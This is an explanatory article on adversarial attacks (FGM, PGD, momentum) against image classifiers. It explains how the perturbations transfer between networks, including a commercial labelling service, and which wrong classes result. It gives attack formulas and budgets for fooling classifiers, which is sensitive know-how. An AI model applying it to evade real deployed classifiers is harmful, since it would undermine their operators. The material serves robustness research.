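# How FGM, PGD and momentum attacks transfer between image classifiers, and which wrong class they produce

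## The three attacks and the three possible outcomes of a transfer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it after labelling the original correctly. The change can be too small for a person to notice. A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools another, even one with a different design, and this is called transfer. The second classifier may give the same wrong label as the first or a different one, but most measurements of transfer record only that it was wrong.

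The fast gradient method (FGM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative method (MIM) are three standard ways to make adversarial examples. All three use the loss gradient.

### The loss gradient, and why a second model comes in

A neural network receives a picture $x$ as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The network computes a score $z_c(x)$ for every class $c$, converts the scores into probabilities $p_c(x)$ that add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, is the usual measure of how wrong the network is about a picture whose true class is $y$. The loss is about 0.09 when the network gives the true class a probability of 91%, and 4.6 when it gives 1%.

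The loss gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ has one entry for each pixel value in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, compares attacking a network with training it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. In their example, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a computed noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

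*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Raising each value by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive, and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative, increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of values, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a shift of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changes the sum by about 590 times the average size of the weights. The paper argues that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

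Computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial service does not have. The outsider can instead make the adversarial example on their own network (the source model) and then submit it to the service's network (the receiving model, which papers usually call the target or victim model). *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker does not need to interact with the receiving model while preparing the picture. Trying examples on a second model is also scientifically useful, because if two separately trained networks fail on the same altered picture, they have something in common, and the particular wrong answers they give are a clue to what it is.

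### FGM, PGD and MIM

An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer. It tries to make the loss on the true class as large as possible within the budget:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\|x'-x\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and instead minimizes $J(x', t)$ under the same bound.

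**FGM** spends the whole budget in one step along the gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2}.$$

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and $\epsilon$ is 1, which is unrealistically large but simplifies the arithmetic. The gradient's length is 5, so FGM moves the picture by $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, the most that any move of length 1 could raise it. The targeted form uses the gradient of $J(x,t)$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

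Writing out the gradient shows where each version pushes. For the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = \sum_{c \ne y} p_c(x)\,\big(\nabla_x z_c(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)\big).$$

An untargeted step therefore raises the score of every wrong class relative to the true one, weighting each by the probability the source model already gives it, so the step favours the most probable wrong class. A targeted step raises the score of $t$, however implausible $t$ was. The formula also explains why FGM divides by the gradient's length. When the source model gives the true class a probability near 1, every $p_c$ in the sum is tiny, and so is the raw gradient.

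**PGD** takes many small steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each.

1. Start at $x_0 = x$, or at a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. From the current picture $x_k$, step to $u = x_k + \alpha\, \nabla_x J(x_k,y) / \|\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\|_2$.
3. If $u$ lies further than $\epsilon$ from the original, shrink the total change back to length $\epsilon$, so that $x_{k+1} = x + \epsilon\,(u-x)/\|u-x\|_2$. Otherwise keep $x_{k+1} = u$.
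4. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Step 3 is the projection. With $\epsilon = 1$, a total change of $(0.9, 1.2)$ has length 1.5, so projection scales it down to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The targeted form again uses $J(x_k, t)$ and a minus sign. The word "descent" is confusing because the untargeted attack increases the loss, which is the same as descent on the negated loss.

PGD became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They restarted an L-infinity version (the other common bound, explained below) from up to 100,000 random points around a single picture. The final losses were nearly equal, but the runs ended far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. Two runs on one picture can thus produce quite different changes that are about equally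 damaging, so it helps to know whether a study used a random start. Papers also differ in what they call PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) uses the name for the plain iterative method, while *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) keeps it for the version that starts at a random point and clips.

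**MIM** comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Their complaint about plain iteration was that it follows the local gradient greedily and ends on some peak of the loss peculiar to the source model. MIM steps along a running sum of past gradients instead:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\frac{g_{k+1}}{\|g_{k+1}\|_2}.$$

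The sum starts at $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and $\mu = 0$ gives the plain iterative method. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, $\|\cdot\|_1$, because gradients vary a lot in size from step to step and a single large one would otherwise dominate; they note that any other measure of size would do. They set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so the steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$ and the attack needs no projection. For a targeted attack, the sum uses gradients of $J(x_k,t)$ and the step has a minus sign.

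Plain iteration and MIM behave differently when successive gradients point in different directions. With $\epsilon = 1$ still, two steps of length 0.5, and a first gradient of $(3, 4)$ as before, both begin by moving $(0.3, 0.4)$. Suppose the gradient at this new point is $(3, -4)$, which still points right, but down instead of up.

Plain iteration follows the new gradient, moves $(0.3, -0.4)$ and finishes at $(0.6, 0)$. Its vertical moves cancel, so it uses only 0.6 of its budget. MIM with $\mu = 1$ adds the two normalised gradients, $(0.43, 0.57)$ and $(0.43, -0.57)$, to get $(0.86, 0)$. Because the vertical parts cancel before the step, the whole second step goes to the right, $(0.5, 0)$, and MIM finishes at $(0.8, 0.4)$, a total perturbation of length 0.89. With $\mu = 0.5$ the older gradient counts for half, the sum is $(0.64, -0.29)$, and MIM turns downward less sharply than plain iteration.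 The method is based on the hope that directions on which successive gradients agree are less specific to one network.

Each of the three attacks has a better-known L-infinity version. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), whose L2 counterpart is FGM; Mądry and colleagues' main attack was L-infinity PGD; and Dong and colleagues' main method was MI-FGSM. The L-infinity bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value rather than the overall length of the change. Maini and colleagues derive both the L2 and L-infinity steps from one rule, which is to take the move that raises a linear loss most among those the norm allows. Under the L-infinity norm, that move changes every value by the full allowance, so $\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ replaces the gradient divided by its length. Projection clips each pixel's change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.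 MI-FGSM keeps the same running sum and takes its sign only when updating the image.

For the gradient $(3, 4)$ with $\epsilon = 1$, FGSM moves by $(1, 1)$. It would make the same move for the gradient $(3, 0.01)$, where FGM would move almost entirely along the first coordinate. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) objects to sign-based attacks mainly because they discard these magnitudes. Taking the sign also undoes some of the effect of momentum. MIM's sum of $(0.64, -0.29)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, which lowers the second coordinate by 1, while the L2 version lowers it by about 0.4.

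### Unfooled, different mistake, same mistake

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) sorts every attempted transfer by the receiving model's prediction. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the source model classifies the adversarial version as a dog. The receiving model is unfooled if it still predicts "cat", makes a different mistake if it predicts "frog", and makes the same mistake if it predicts "dog".

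Write $F_1$ for the source model, $F_2$ for the receiving model, $x'$ for the adversarial version of $x$, and $y_1$ for the wrong class the source model predicts. The ratios count only pictures for which

$$F_1(x) = y, \qquad F_2(x) = y, \qquad F_1(x') = y_1 \ne y.$$

Both models must get the clean picture right, and the adversarial version must fool the source model. Over those pictures,

- the unfooled ratio is $P[F_2(x') = y]$,
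- the different-mistake ratio is $P[F_2(x') \notin \{y, y_1\}]$,
- the same-mistake ratio is $P[F_2(x') = y_1]$.

The three probabilities sum to one. The last two sum to the fooled ratio, $P[F_2(x') \ne y]$, which is what people usually mean by untargeted transfer.

Waseda and colleagues ran targeted PGD on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L2 budget of 1.0 and ten steps. The source was ResNet-18 and the receiver was VGG-16, two common convolutional networks. The attack failed to fool ResNet-18 on 414 pictures, which are excluded. Of the remaining 4,586, VGG-16 classified 3,910 correctly (an unfooled ratio of 85.3%), made a different mistake from ResNet-18 on 250 (a different-mistake ratio of 5.5%) and made the same mistake on 426 (a same-mistake ratio of 9.3%). Among the 676 pictures that fooled both models, the same-mistake share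 is 63%. Both 9.3% and 63% describe how often the two models agreed on a wrong class, but the first is a share of all pictures that fooled ResNet-18, and the second is a share of only those that also fooled VGG-16.

The same problem affects the oldest count of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on two simpler classifiers, a softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. Among pictures that fooled the deep network, the softmax model gave the same wrong class as the deep network 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Among pictures that fooled both the deep network and the simpler model being compared with it, the figures were 84.6% and 54.3%. Dividing each model's first figure by its second implies that the examples fooled the softmax model about 65% of the time and the RBF network about 29%.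 Much of the gap between 54.6% and 16.0% therefore comes from how often each model erred at all.

The filter's requirement on clean pictures keeps a receiving model's ordinary errors from being counted as successful transfers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) restricted their test set for the same reason in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. The filter also requires the source model to err, because otherwise there would be no $y_1$ to compare with.

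The drawback of the second requirement is that each ratio covers only examples that fooled the model they were made on, and attacks differ greatly in how often they achieve this. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, only 49.2% of the one-step FGSM examples made on the network ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 itself. The requirement would discard about half of these examples, and the rest may not be typical. Wang and colleagues' own success rate is the share of all adversarial examples that the receiving model gets wrong, so it is a different quantity from Waseda and colleagues' fooled ratio, even though both measure untargeted transfer.

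A same mistake is a target hit only when the source model answered with the target class, $y_1 = t$. Suppose a targeted attack aims a cat picture at "truck", and the source model answers "dog". The attack has fooled the source model, so the picture counts. If the receiving model also answers "dog", that is a same mistake, but the attack has missed its target. If the receiving model answers "truck", the attack has hit its target, but the picture is recorded as a different mistake. This distinction probably matters most for targeted FGM, which takes a single step and so cannot correct its course. An untargeted attack has no target, so its same-mistake ratio measures only agreement between the models.

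### How much agreement would guessing produce?

Suppose the receiving model, once fooled, picked one of the wrong classes at random. With $K$ classes there are $K - 1$ wrong ones, so the same-mistake share of fooled cases would be $1/(K-1)$. That is 1/9, or 11.1%, with ten classes, and 1/99, or about 1%, with a hundred. The 63% above is far higher than 11.1%. (The 9.3% is not comparable with it, since its denominator includes unfooled pictures.)

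For untargeted attacks, beating this baseline proves rather little, because models do not spread their errors evenly. Imagine that two models have nothing in common except that each, when it errs on a cat, answers "dog" 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining eight classes. Choosing independently, they would agree on $0.6^2 + 8 \times 0.05^2 = 38\%$ of jointly misclassified cats. In general the expected agreement for true class $y$ is

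$$\sum_{c \ne y} q_1(c \mid y)\, q_2(c \mid y),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two models' distributions of wrong answers.

Real skews can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network and found that 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog", while five of the ten classes never came up. Two models with that skew would agree at least 31% of the time if they chose independently, compared with 10% if they guessed evenly over ten classes. These inputs were noise rather than adversarial examples, but skew can also make models agree on adversarial examples, especially because an untargeted gradient already tends to push inputs towards the source model's runner-up class. A better baseline would estimate $q_1$ and $q_2$ for each true class and compare the observed agreement with the sum above.

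Choosing targets at random largely removes the problem, because if either distribution in the sum is uniform, the result is $1/(K-1)$ regardless of the other. Waseda and colleagues drew a random target for each picture, so the right baseline is close to 1/9 for the pictures where their attack drove the source model to its target. It is not exactly 1/9 because targets that are easy to reach will be over-represented among those pictures. Liu and colleagues chose each target by hand to be far in meaning from the true class. For such targets, a uniform baseline is probably too high, because models seldom make those mistakes on their own.

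### Putting budgets on one scale

An L2 budget of 1.0 allows a smaller average change per pixel on a larger picture, because it is spread over more pixels. Liu and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which can be compared across picture sizes. For a change of L2 length $\epsilon$ on a picture with $N$ values, it is $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$. Multiplying by 255 converts it to the 0-to-255 scale. CIFAR-10 pictures have $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so a budget of 1.0 gives a root-mean-square change of $255/\sqrt{3072} \approx 4.6$.

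Conversely, if every value changes by the full L-infinity budget, the L2 length is that budget times $\sqrt{N}$. The table shows both conversions for the main budgets of three studies. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and STL-10 is a set of larger colour photographs in ten classes.

| Pictures | Values per picture | Stated budget | Root-mean-square change | L2 length |
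|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (Waseda and colleagues) | 784 | L2, 1.0 | 9.1/255 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (Waseda and colleagues) | 3,072 | L2, 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 1.0 |
| STL-10 (Waseda and colleagues) | 27,648 | L2, 5.0 | 7.7/255 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 3,072 | L-infinity, 8/255 | up to 8/255 | up to 1.7 |
| ImageNet at 224 pixels (Wang and colleagues) | 150,528 | L-infinity, 16/255 | up to 16/255 | up to 24 |

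Liu and colleagues' ImageNet attacks change images more than any of these, with a root-mean-square change of around 23/255. Waseda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks make the smallest changes, at about a fifth of that. The difference in perturbation size alone could explain a difference in transfer between those two studies.

The "up to" in the table matters because some attacks come closer to the maximum than others. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full amount, so its perturbation is close to the maximum length. MI-FGSM with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ reaches the limit on a given pixel only if all $T$ steps push that pixel in the same direction. Lengths also differ under an L2 bound. In the two-pixel example, FGM's perturbation had length 1, MIM's 0.89 and plain iteration's 0.6, all with the same limit. Waseda and colleagues give PGD ten steps of $\epsilon/5$, twice the distance it needs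 to reach the boundary, so it can change direction and still reach the limit. They do not state MIM's decay factor or whether PGD began from a random point.

Equal root-mean-square change does not guarantee equal strength either. An L2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change a single pixel value from 0 to 1, which no L-infinity budget in the table allows. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, the same change per pixel also has more effect on a larger picture, because the effects of more pixels add up. The conversion is still good enough to show that two studies used very different budgets.

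## Five ImageNet networks: misclassification transfers, the chosen class does not

At ICLR 2017, Liu and colleagues presented the first large study to test separately whether a second network misclassifies an adversarial example and whether it predicts the class the attacker chose. Most earlier experiments used small datasets with ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so two networks that misclassify the same picture could predict different classes from the 999 wrong ones.

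### The experiment

The study used five publicly available trained networks. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share one design and differ in depth, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have their own design. Liu and colleagues randomly chose 100 pictures that all five networks classify correctly, and picked a target class for each by hand. For example, the target for a viaduct was "window screen", and the target for a broom was "jacamar", a tropical bird. Each network served in turn as the source, with the other four as receivers.

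Their fast gradient attack is FGM. The untargeted version uses the loss $\log(1-p_y)$ instead of $-\log p_y$, but both gradients point in the direction that lowers $p_y$ fastest, so steps of the same length are identical. They also ran an optimisation-based attack, which recomputes the gradient 100 times, as PGD does, but never projects. It updates the picture with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and the learning rate controls how much the picture changes.

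For the main comparison, both attacks were tuned to a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels out of 255, which is an L2 length of roughly 35 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Random Gaussian noise of the same size cut accuracy from 100% to 86% on ResNet-101 and to 67% on GoogLeNet, with the other three networks in between.

### Fooling a second network

After an untargeted fast gradient attack, the receiving networks classified 7% to 25% of the pictures correctly, depending on the pair, and 18% on average. The source networks classified 1% to 5% correctly. The optimisation-based attack used 99 more gradients and fooled every source network on every picture, but it did not transfer better. The receiving networks classified 5% to 39% of its pictures correctly, and 20% on average.

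The attacks transferred this often only with the large budget. With a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, the optimisation-based attack made every source network misclassify every picture, but the receiving networks classified 84% to 100% of the altered pictures correctly. A longer step does not always help an attack transfer. On one picture, as the step along VGG-16's gradient grew, ResNet-152's prediction went from right to wrong and back more than once before it stayed wrong.

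Attacks did not reliably transfer best among the three ResNets. Under the fast gradient attack, ResNet-152 kept 19% accuracy on examples made on ResNet-101, 25% on those made on ResNet-50 and 20% on those made on VGG-16. With 100 pictures, a rate near 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so this test could easily miss a moderate advantage within the ResNet family.

The choice of pictures matters even in larger samples. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 pictures from 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven networks all classified correctly. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest samples. That is about what sampling error predicts for the extremes of so many samples, and with 100 pictures the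 spread would be roughly three times as wide. The main result still holds, because for every pair of networks accuracy was at least 48 percentage points lower under the fast gradient attack than under noise of the same size.

Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the ResNets' weak results either. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared pairs of networks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a five-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 15/255. Examples made on one VGG network fooled another about 91% of the time, while those made on networks outside the family did so at most 59% of the time. But examples made on DenseNet-161, which has a different design, fooled ResNet-101 55% of the time, while those made on ResNet-18 fooled it only 43% of the time.

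### Which wrong class the untargeted attacks produced

Liu and colleagues also report how often two networks gave the same wrong class when both misclassified an example made on VGG-16. Combining these percentages with the accuracies above gives counts for the 99 fast gradient examples that fooled VGG-16.

| Receiving network | Unfooled | Different mistake | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 67 | 18 |
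| ResNet-101 | 15 | 68 | 16 |
| ResNet-152 | 19 | 66 | 14 |
| GoogLeNet | 6 | 79 | 14 |

When two networks both misclassify an image, they usually choose different wrong classes. They choose the same one 15% to 21% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they picked classes uniformly at random.

Only a little of this agreement arises because the networks favour the same few labels. Under the optimisation-based attack, "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong answer for both VGG-16 (15%) and ResNet-50 (12%). If each network's wrong answers were drawn independently from its overall distribution of wrong answers, the two would agree on 2% to 4% of the images both misclassified. They agreed on 23%. Chance agreement is probably somewhat higher than 2% to 4%, because each true class is more easily confused with some classes than with others, but a hundred images spread over 1,000 classes are far too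 few to estimate this effect.

The ResNets showed no clear advantage in fooling one another, but they did resemble one another in their wrong answers. When two ResNets both misclassified one of these VGG-16 examples, they predicted the same wrong class 24% to 35% of the time, more often than any ResNet agreed with VGG-16. The optimisation-based attack and FGSM produced the same pattern. Network design may therefore affect which wrong class a network predicts even when it has little visible effect on the fooled ratio.

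### Hitting a chosen class

With the targeted version of the optimisation-based attack, the source network predicted the chosen class for all 100 pictures. On the other networks, the target hit rate was between 0% and 4%. Raising the root-mean-square change to about 31 levels left it between 0% and 5%. Counting a hit whenever the target was among the receiving network's five most probable classes brought it to at most 10%.

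The source always predicted the target, so every hit here is also a same mistake, and these rates can be compared with the 14 to 18 same mistakes per 99 in the table. The lower rate is not surprising, since an untargeted attack can succeed with the source's runner-up class, while few networks would mistake a broom for a jacamar without an attack.

Targeted examples that miss their target can still make the receiving model misclassify. Liu and colleagues submitted the 100 targeted examples made on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of them, but labels close to the target for only 2%. Liu and colleagues judged the matches by eye because Clarifai has its own list of labels.

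### Why one gradient step rarely reaches a chosen class

The targeted fast gradient attack rarely succeeds even on the network used to compute it. For each of the five source networks, it produced the target class on one picture in 100, and for most pictures no step length would have done so. The attack only moves the picture along a single line, so it can succeed only if that line passes through the region the network assigns to the target class.

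Liu and colleagues mapped the class each network predicted across a plane through one picture of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's untargeted gradient, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. The plane contained 9 classes for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. A line in this plane can therefore cross at most 21 of the 1,000 classes for any of these networks.

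In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a similar concentration using single perturbations that each fool a network on most ImageNet pictures. GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered pictures to a few "dominant" labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. If so, a line leaving the true class would tend to enter one of those regions, and a hand-picked target is seldom one of the dominant labels.

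The number of classes only partly explains why long targeted steps fail, because a targeted gradient initially raises the target's score rather than pointing in an arbitrary direction. Suppose that every class score were a linear function of the pixels, with gradients of equal length and perpendicular to one another. Along the targeted direction, the target's score would rise, the true class's score would fall and the other 998 would stay constant, so a long enough step would always reach the target class. Since long steps fail, the scores must stop changing linearly well before the image reaches that class.

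The anemone-fish plots show such bending. A step backwards along VGG-16's gradient at first makes the true class more probable but, like a forward step, it leads to a misclassification much sooner than a step in a random direction. An iterative attack recomputes its direction to correct for the bending, which is why the optimisation-based attack could reach every target class on its source network.

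### Perpendicular gradients, aligned boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations that align with the weights of different models. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found almost no alignment between different networks' gradients. They measured the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients on the same picture, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets and 0.01 to 0.02 for all other pairs.

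Yet in the anemone-fish plane, all five networks had nearly the same boundary around the true class, and a fairly short move along VGG-16's gradient took the image across all five boundaries. This looks contradictory, because following VGG-16's gradient should barely affect ResNet-152 if the two networks' gradients are almost perpendicular.

Misclassification transfers partly because the step is long. *DeepFool* (2015) estimates that the smallest change that fools GoogLeNet on ImageNet is 0.19% of the picture's L2 length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give an average length that works out at 196 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the nearest boundary is about 0.37 away. A step of length 35 that has a cosine of 0.02 with the receiving network's gradient moves the picture $35 \times 0.02 = 0.7$ along that gradient, nearly twice the distance needed to reach the boundary.

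The same arithmetic explains why random noise does so much less. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundaries are flat enough, a step in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest step that reaches a boundary, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a 224-pixel colour picture $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, which gives a distance of about 145, four times the length of the noise in the control experiment. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with any given gradient. The measured cosines are small, but roughly 4 to 15 times that.

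These are straight-line estimates over distances at which the boundaries bend, so they show only that transfer can be frequent even when cosines are tiny. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), transfer also depends on how large the receiving model's gradients are, which is a related reason not to read too much into a cosine alone.

Another part of the answer, from Wu and colleagues, is that a gradient taken at a single point is noisy. They averaged the source's gradient over many copies of a picture, each with different random noise. This average aligned better with the receiving network's gradient than the raw gradient did, and more copies improved the alignment. For one picture, they then split ResNet-34's gradient into a part along this average and a perpendicular remainder. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the average also changed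 DenseNet-121's prediction, but a large step along the remainder did not. If this is typical, a raw gradient combines a direction that networks share with a lot of detail specific to one network. The shared direction would then move the picture across both networks' decision boundaries, even though the network-specific detail keeps the cosine between their gradients low.

In the region plots, all three ResNets first misclassified the anemone fish as "orange" along VGG-16's gradient, which fits their higher rate of shared wrong answers. Farther from the original picture, the predicted classes differed between networks, even among the ResNets. This evidence comes from one picture and one plane. Only VGG-16's plot has a small hole inside the true class's region, where VGG-16 alone errs. A small perturbation that ends in such a hole makes the source network err but does not transfer, which would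 explain why the small-budget attacks failed.

### Attacking four networks at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Their ensemble attack averages the probabilities that four source networks give the target class $t$, and minimizes

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p^{(i)}_t(x')\Big).$$

They left out each of the five networks in turn and tested the examples on it. The perturbations were larger than before, with a root-mean-square change of 30 to 31 levels, so the fair comparison is with the single-source attacks of that size in the table.

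| Held-out network | Target hit rate, one source (optimisation) | Four sources (optimisation) | Four sources (fast gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0–2% | 46% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 1% |
| ResNet-152 | 1–5% | 38% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1% | 11% | 0% |

These were the first targeted examples that unseen ImageNet networks classified as the target class in large numbers. On Clarifai, the share given a label close to the target rose from 2% to 18%.

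The attack produced the target class on its own source networks at rates from 63% to 99%. It fell short of 100% because the loss depends on the networks' average probability for the target. If three networks give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so changing the fourth network's prediction would reduce the loss only slightly.

An ensemble seems to help most when it contains a network similar to the receiving one. Hit rates were higher on the held-out ResNets, which each had two other ResNets among the sources, than on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no relatives there. Wu and colleagues found the same dependence in targeted ensemble attacks with an L-infinity budget of 20/255. Their plain iterative attack hit the target on VGG-16 for 13% of pictures when the sources were three ResNets and a DenseNet, and for 42% when the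 sources included two other VGG networks.

Untargeted ensemble attacks transferred almost perfectly. The optimisation-based version, with a smaller root-mean-square change of about 17 levels, left held-out networks with 0% to 6% accuracy. The fast gradient version left them with 19% to 23%.

Adding sources did not help the targeted fast gradient attack, which hit the target at most 1% of the time even on the four networks that supplied the gradient. Averaging changes the direction of the line the attack searches, but it still searches only one line. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack is also weak on ensembles because the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular, which makes the ensemble's gradient nearly perpendicular to each of them. That cannot be right if the gradients are equally long, because the sum of four equal perpendicular vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with each. It could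 be right if one network's gradient dominates the sum. VGG-16's may have done so, since under the untargeted attack VGG-16 kept only 1% to 2% accuracy when it was among the sources, while the ResNets kept 10% to 17%.

Researchers still use this attack as a baseline, for example in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), though Wang and colleagues now consider its equal weighting of the sources suboptimal.

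## Measuring the distance between two models' decision boundaries

Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of five networks around one image of an anemone fish, and the boundaries of the true class were nearly the same. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure this closeness and average it over a whole test set.

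### Two distances along a line

Take a picture $x$ that a model $f$ classifies correctly, and a direction $v$ of length 1. The minimum distance is how far one must move from $x$ along $v$ before the model's prediction changes:

$$d_v(f,x) = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,v) \ne f(x)\,\}.$$

The gap between two models' boundaries is the difference between their minimum distances along the same line:

$$\big|\,d_v(F_1,x) - d_v(F_2,x)\,\big|.$$

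The source model $F_1$ supplies the direction, so swapping the two models usually changes the gap.

Suppose the source model's boundary lies 1.6 from the picture along that model's loss gradient, and the gap between the two models' boundaries is 0.3. The receiving model's boundary is then at either 1.3 or 1.9. FGM with an L2 budget of 5 moves the picture a distance of 5 along this line, past both boundaries, so the adversarial example transfers. An attack that stopped at 1.7 would also fool the source model, but it would fool the receiving model only if that model's boundary were at 1.3. The step is certain to cross both boundaries only if it is at least as long as the source distance plus the gap, which is 1.9 here.

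This assumes that once a model starts to err along the line, it keeps erring further out, but ResNet-152 did not always do so. The minimum distance is only the distance to the first change.

### Measurements on digits and malware

Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and a fully connected neural network on two datasets, MNIST and DREBIN. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. DREBIN contains Android applications, which the models label as malicious or harmless from 1,000 yes-or-no features.

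They measured both distances in three directions from each test input:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test input of a different class.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on the source model. They used FGM for logistic regression and the neural network, and another method for the SVM.
- The random direction points to a randomly drawn input that the source model puts in a different class.

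They moved outwards in steps of 0.05 until the prediction changed. On DREBIN, this meant allowing fractional feature values, so most points on those lines do not correspond to any real app.

On both datasets, the boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the source model's boundary. The models' boundaries are therefore close together in general, not only in the adversarial direction. The main exception was the SVM. When it was the source model, the gaps in the adversarial direction were considerably larger. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their SVM trains a separate classifier for each class against all the others, which changes the problem the attack has to solve.

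They then repeated the measurement with two neural networks, using an undefended one as the source. The average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32 when the receiving network was also undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. The source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average. Adding the larger gap gives 2.27, less than half the budget of 5.

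The distance for an individual picture can be much larger than the average. Since distances cannot be negative, an average of at most 2.27 means that the receiving model's boundary lies beyond 5 for at most 45% of pictures. The averages alone therefore guarantee only that at least 55% of the examples cross it, or 61% for the undefended pair. The real figure can be much higher. FGM examples transferred 95% of the time between two similar undefended MNIST networks.

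The L2 budget of 5 is also very large. On a picture with 784 values, it allows a root-mean-square change of about 46 levels out of 255. It is five times the budget of 1.0 that Waseda and colleagues used on Fashion-MNIST pictures of the same size. An FGM step of length 1.0 would be shorter than the average distance to the source model's boundary in this experiment.

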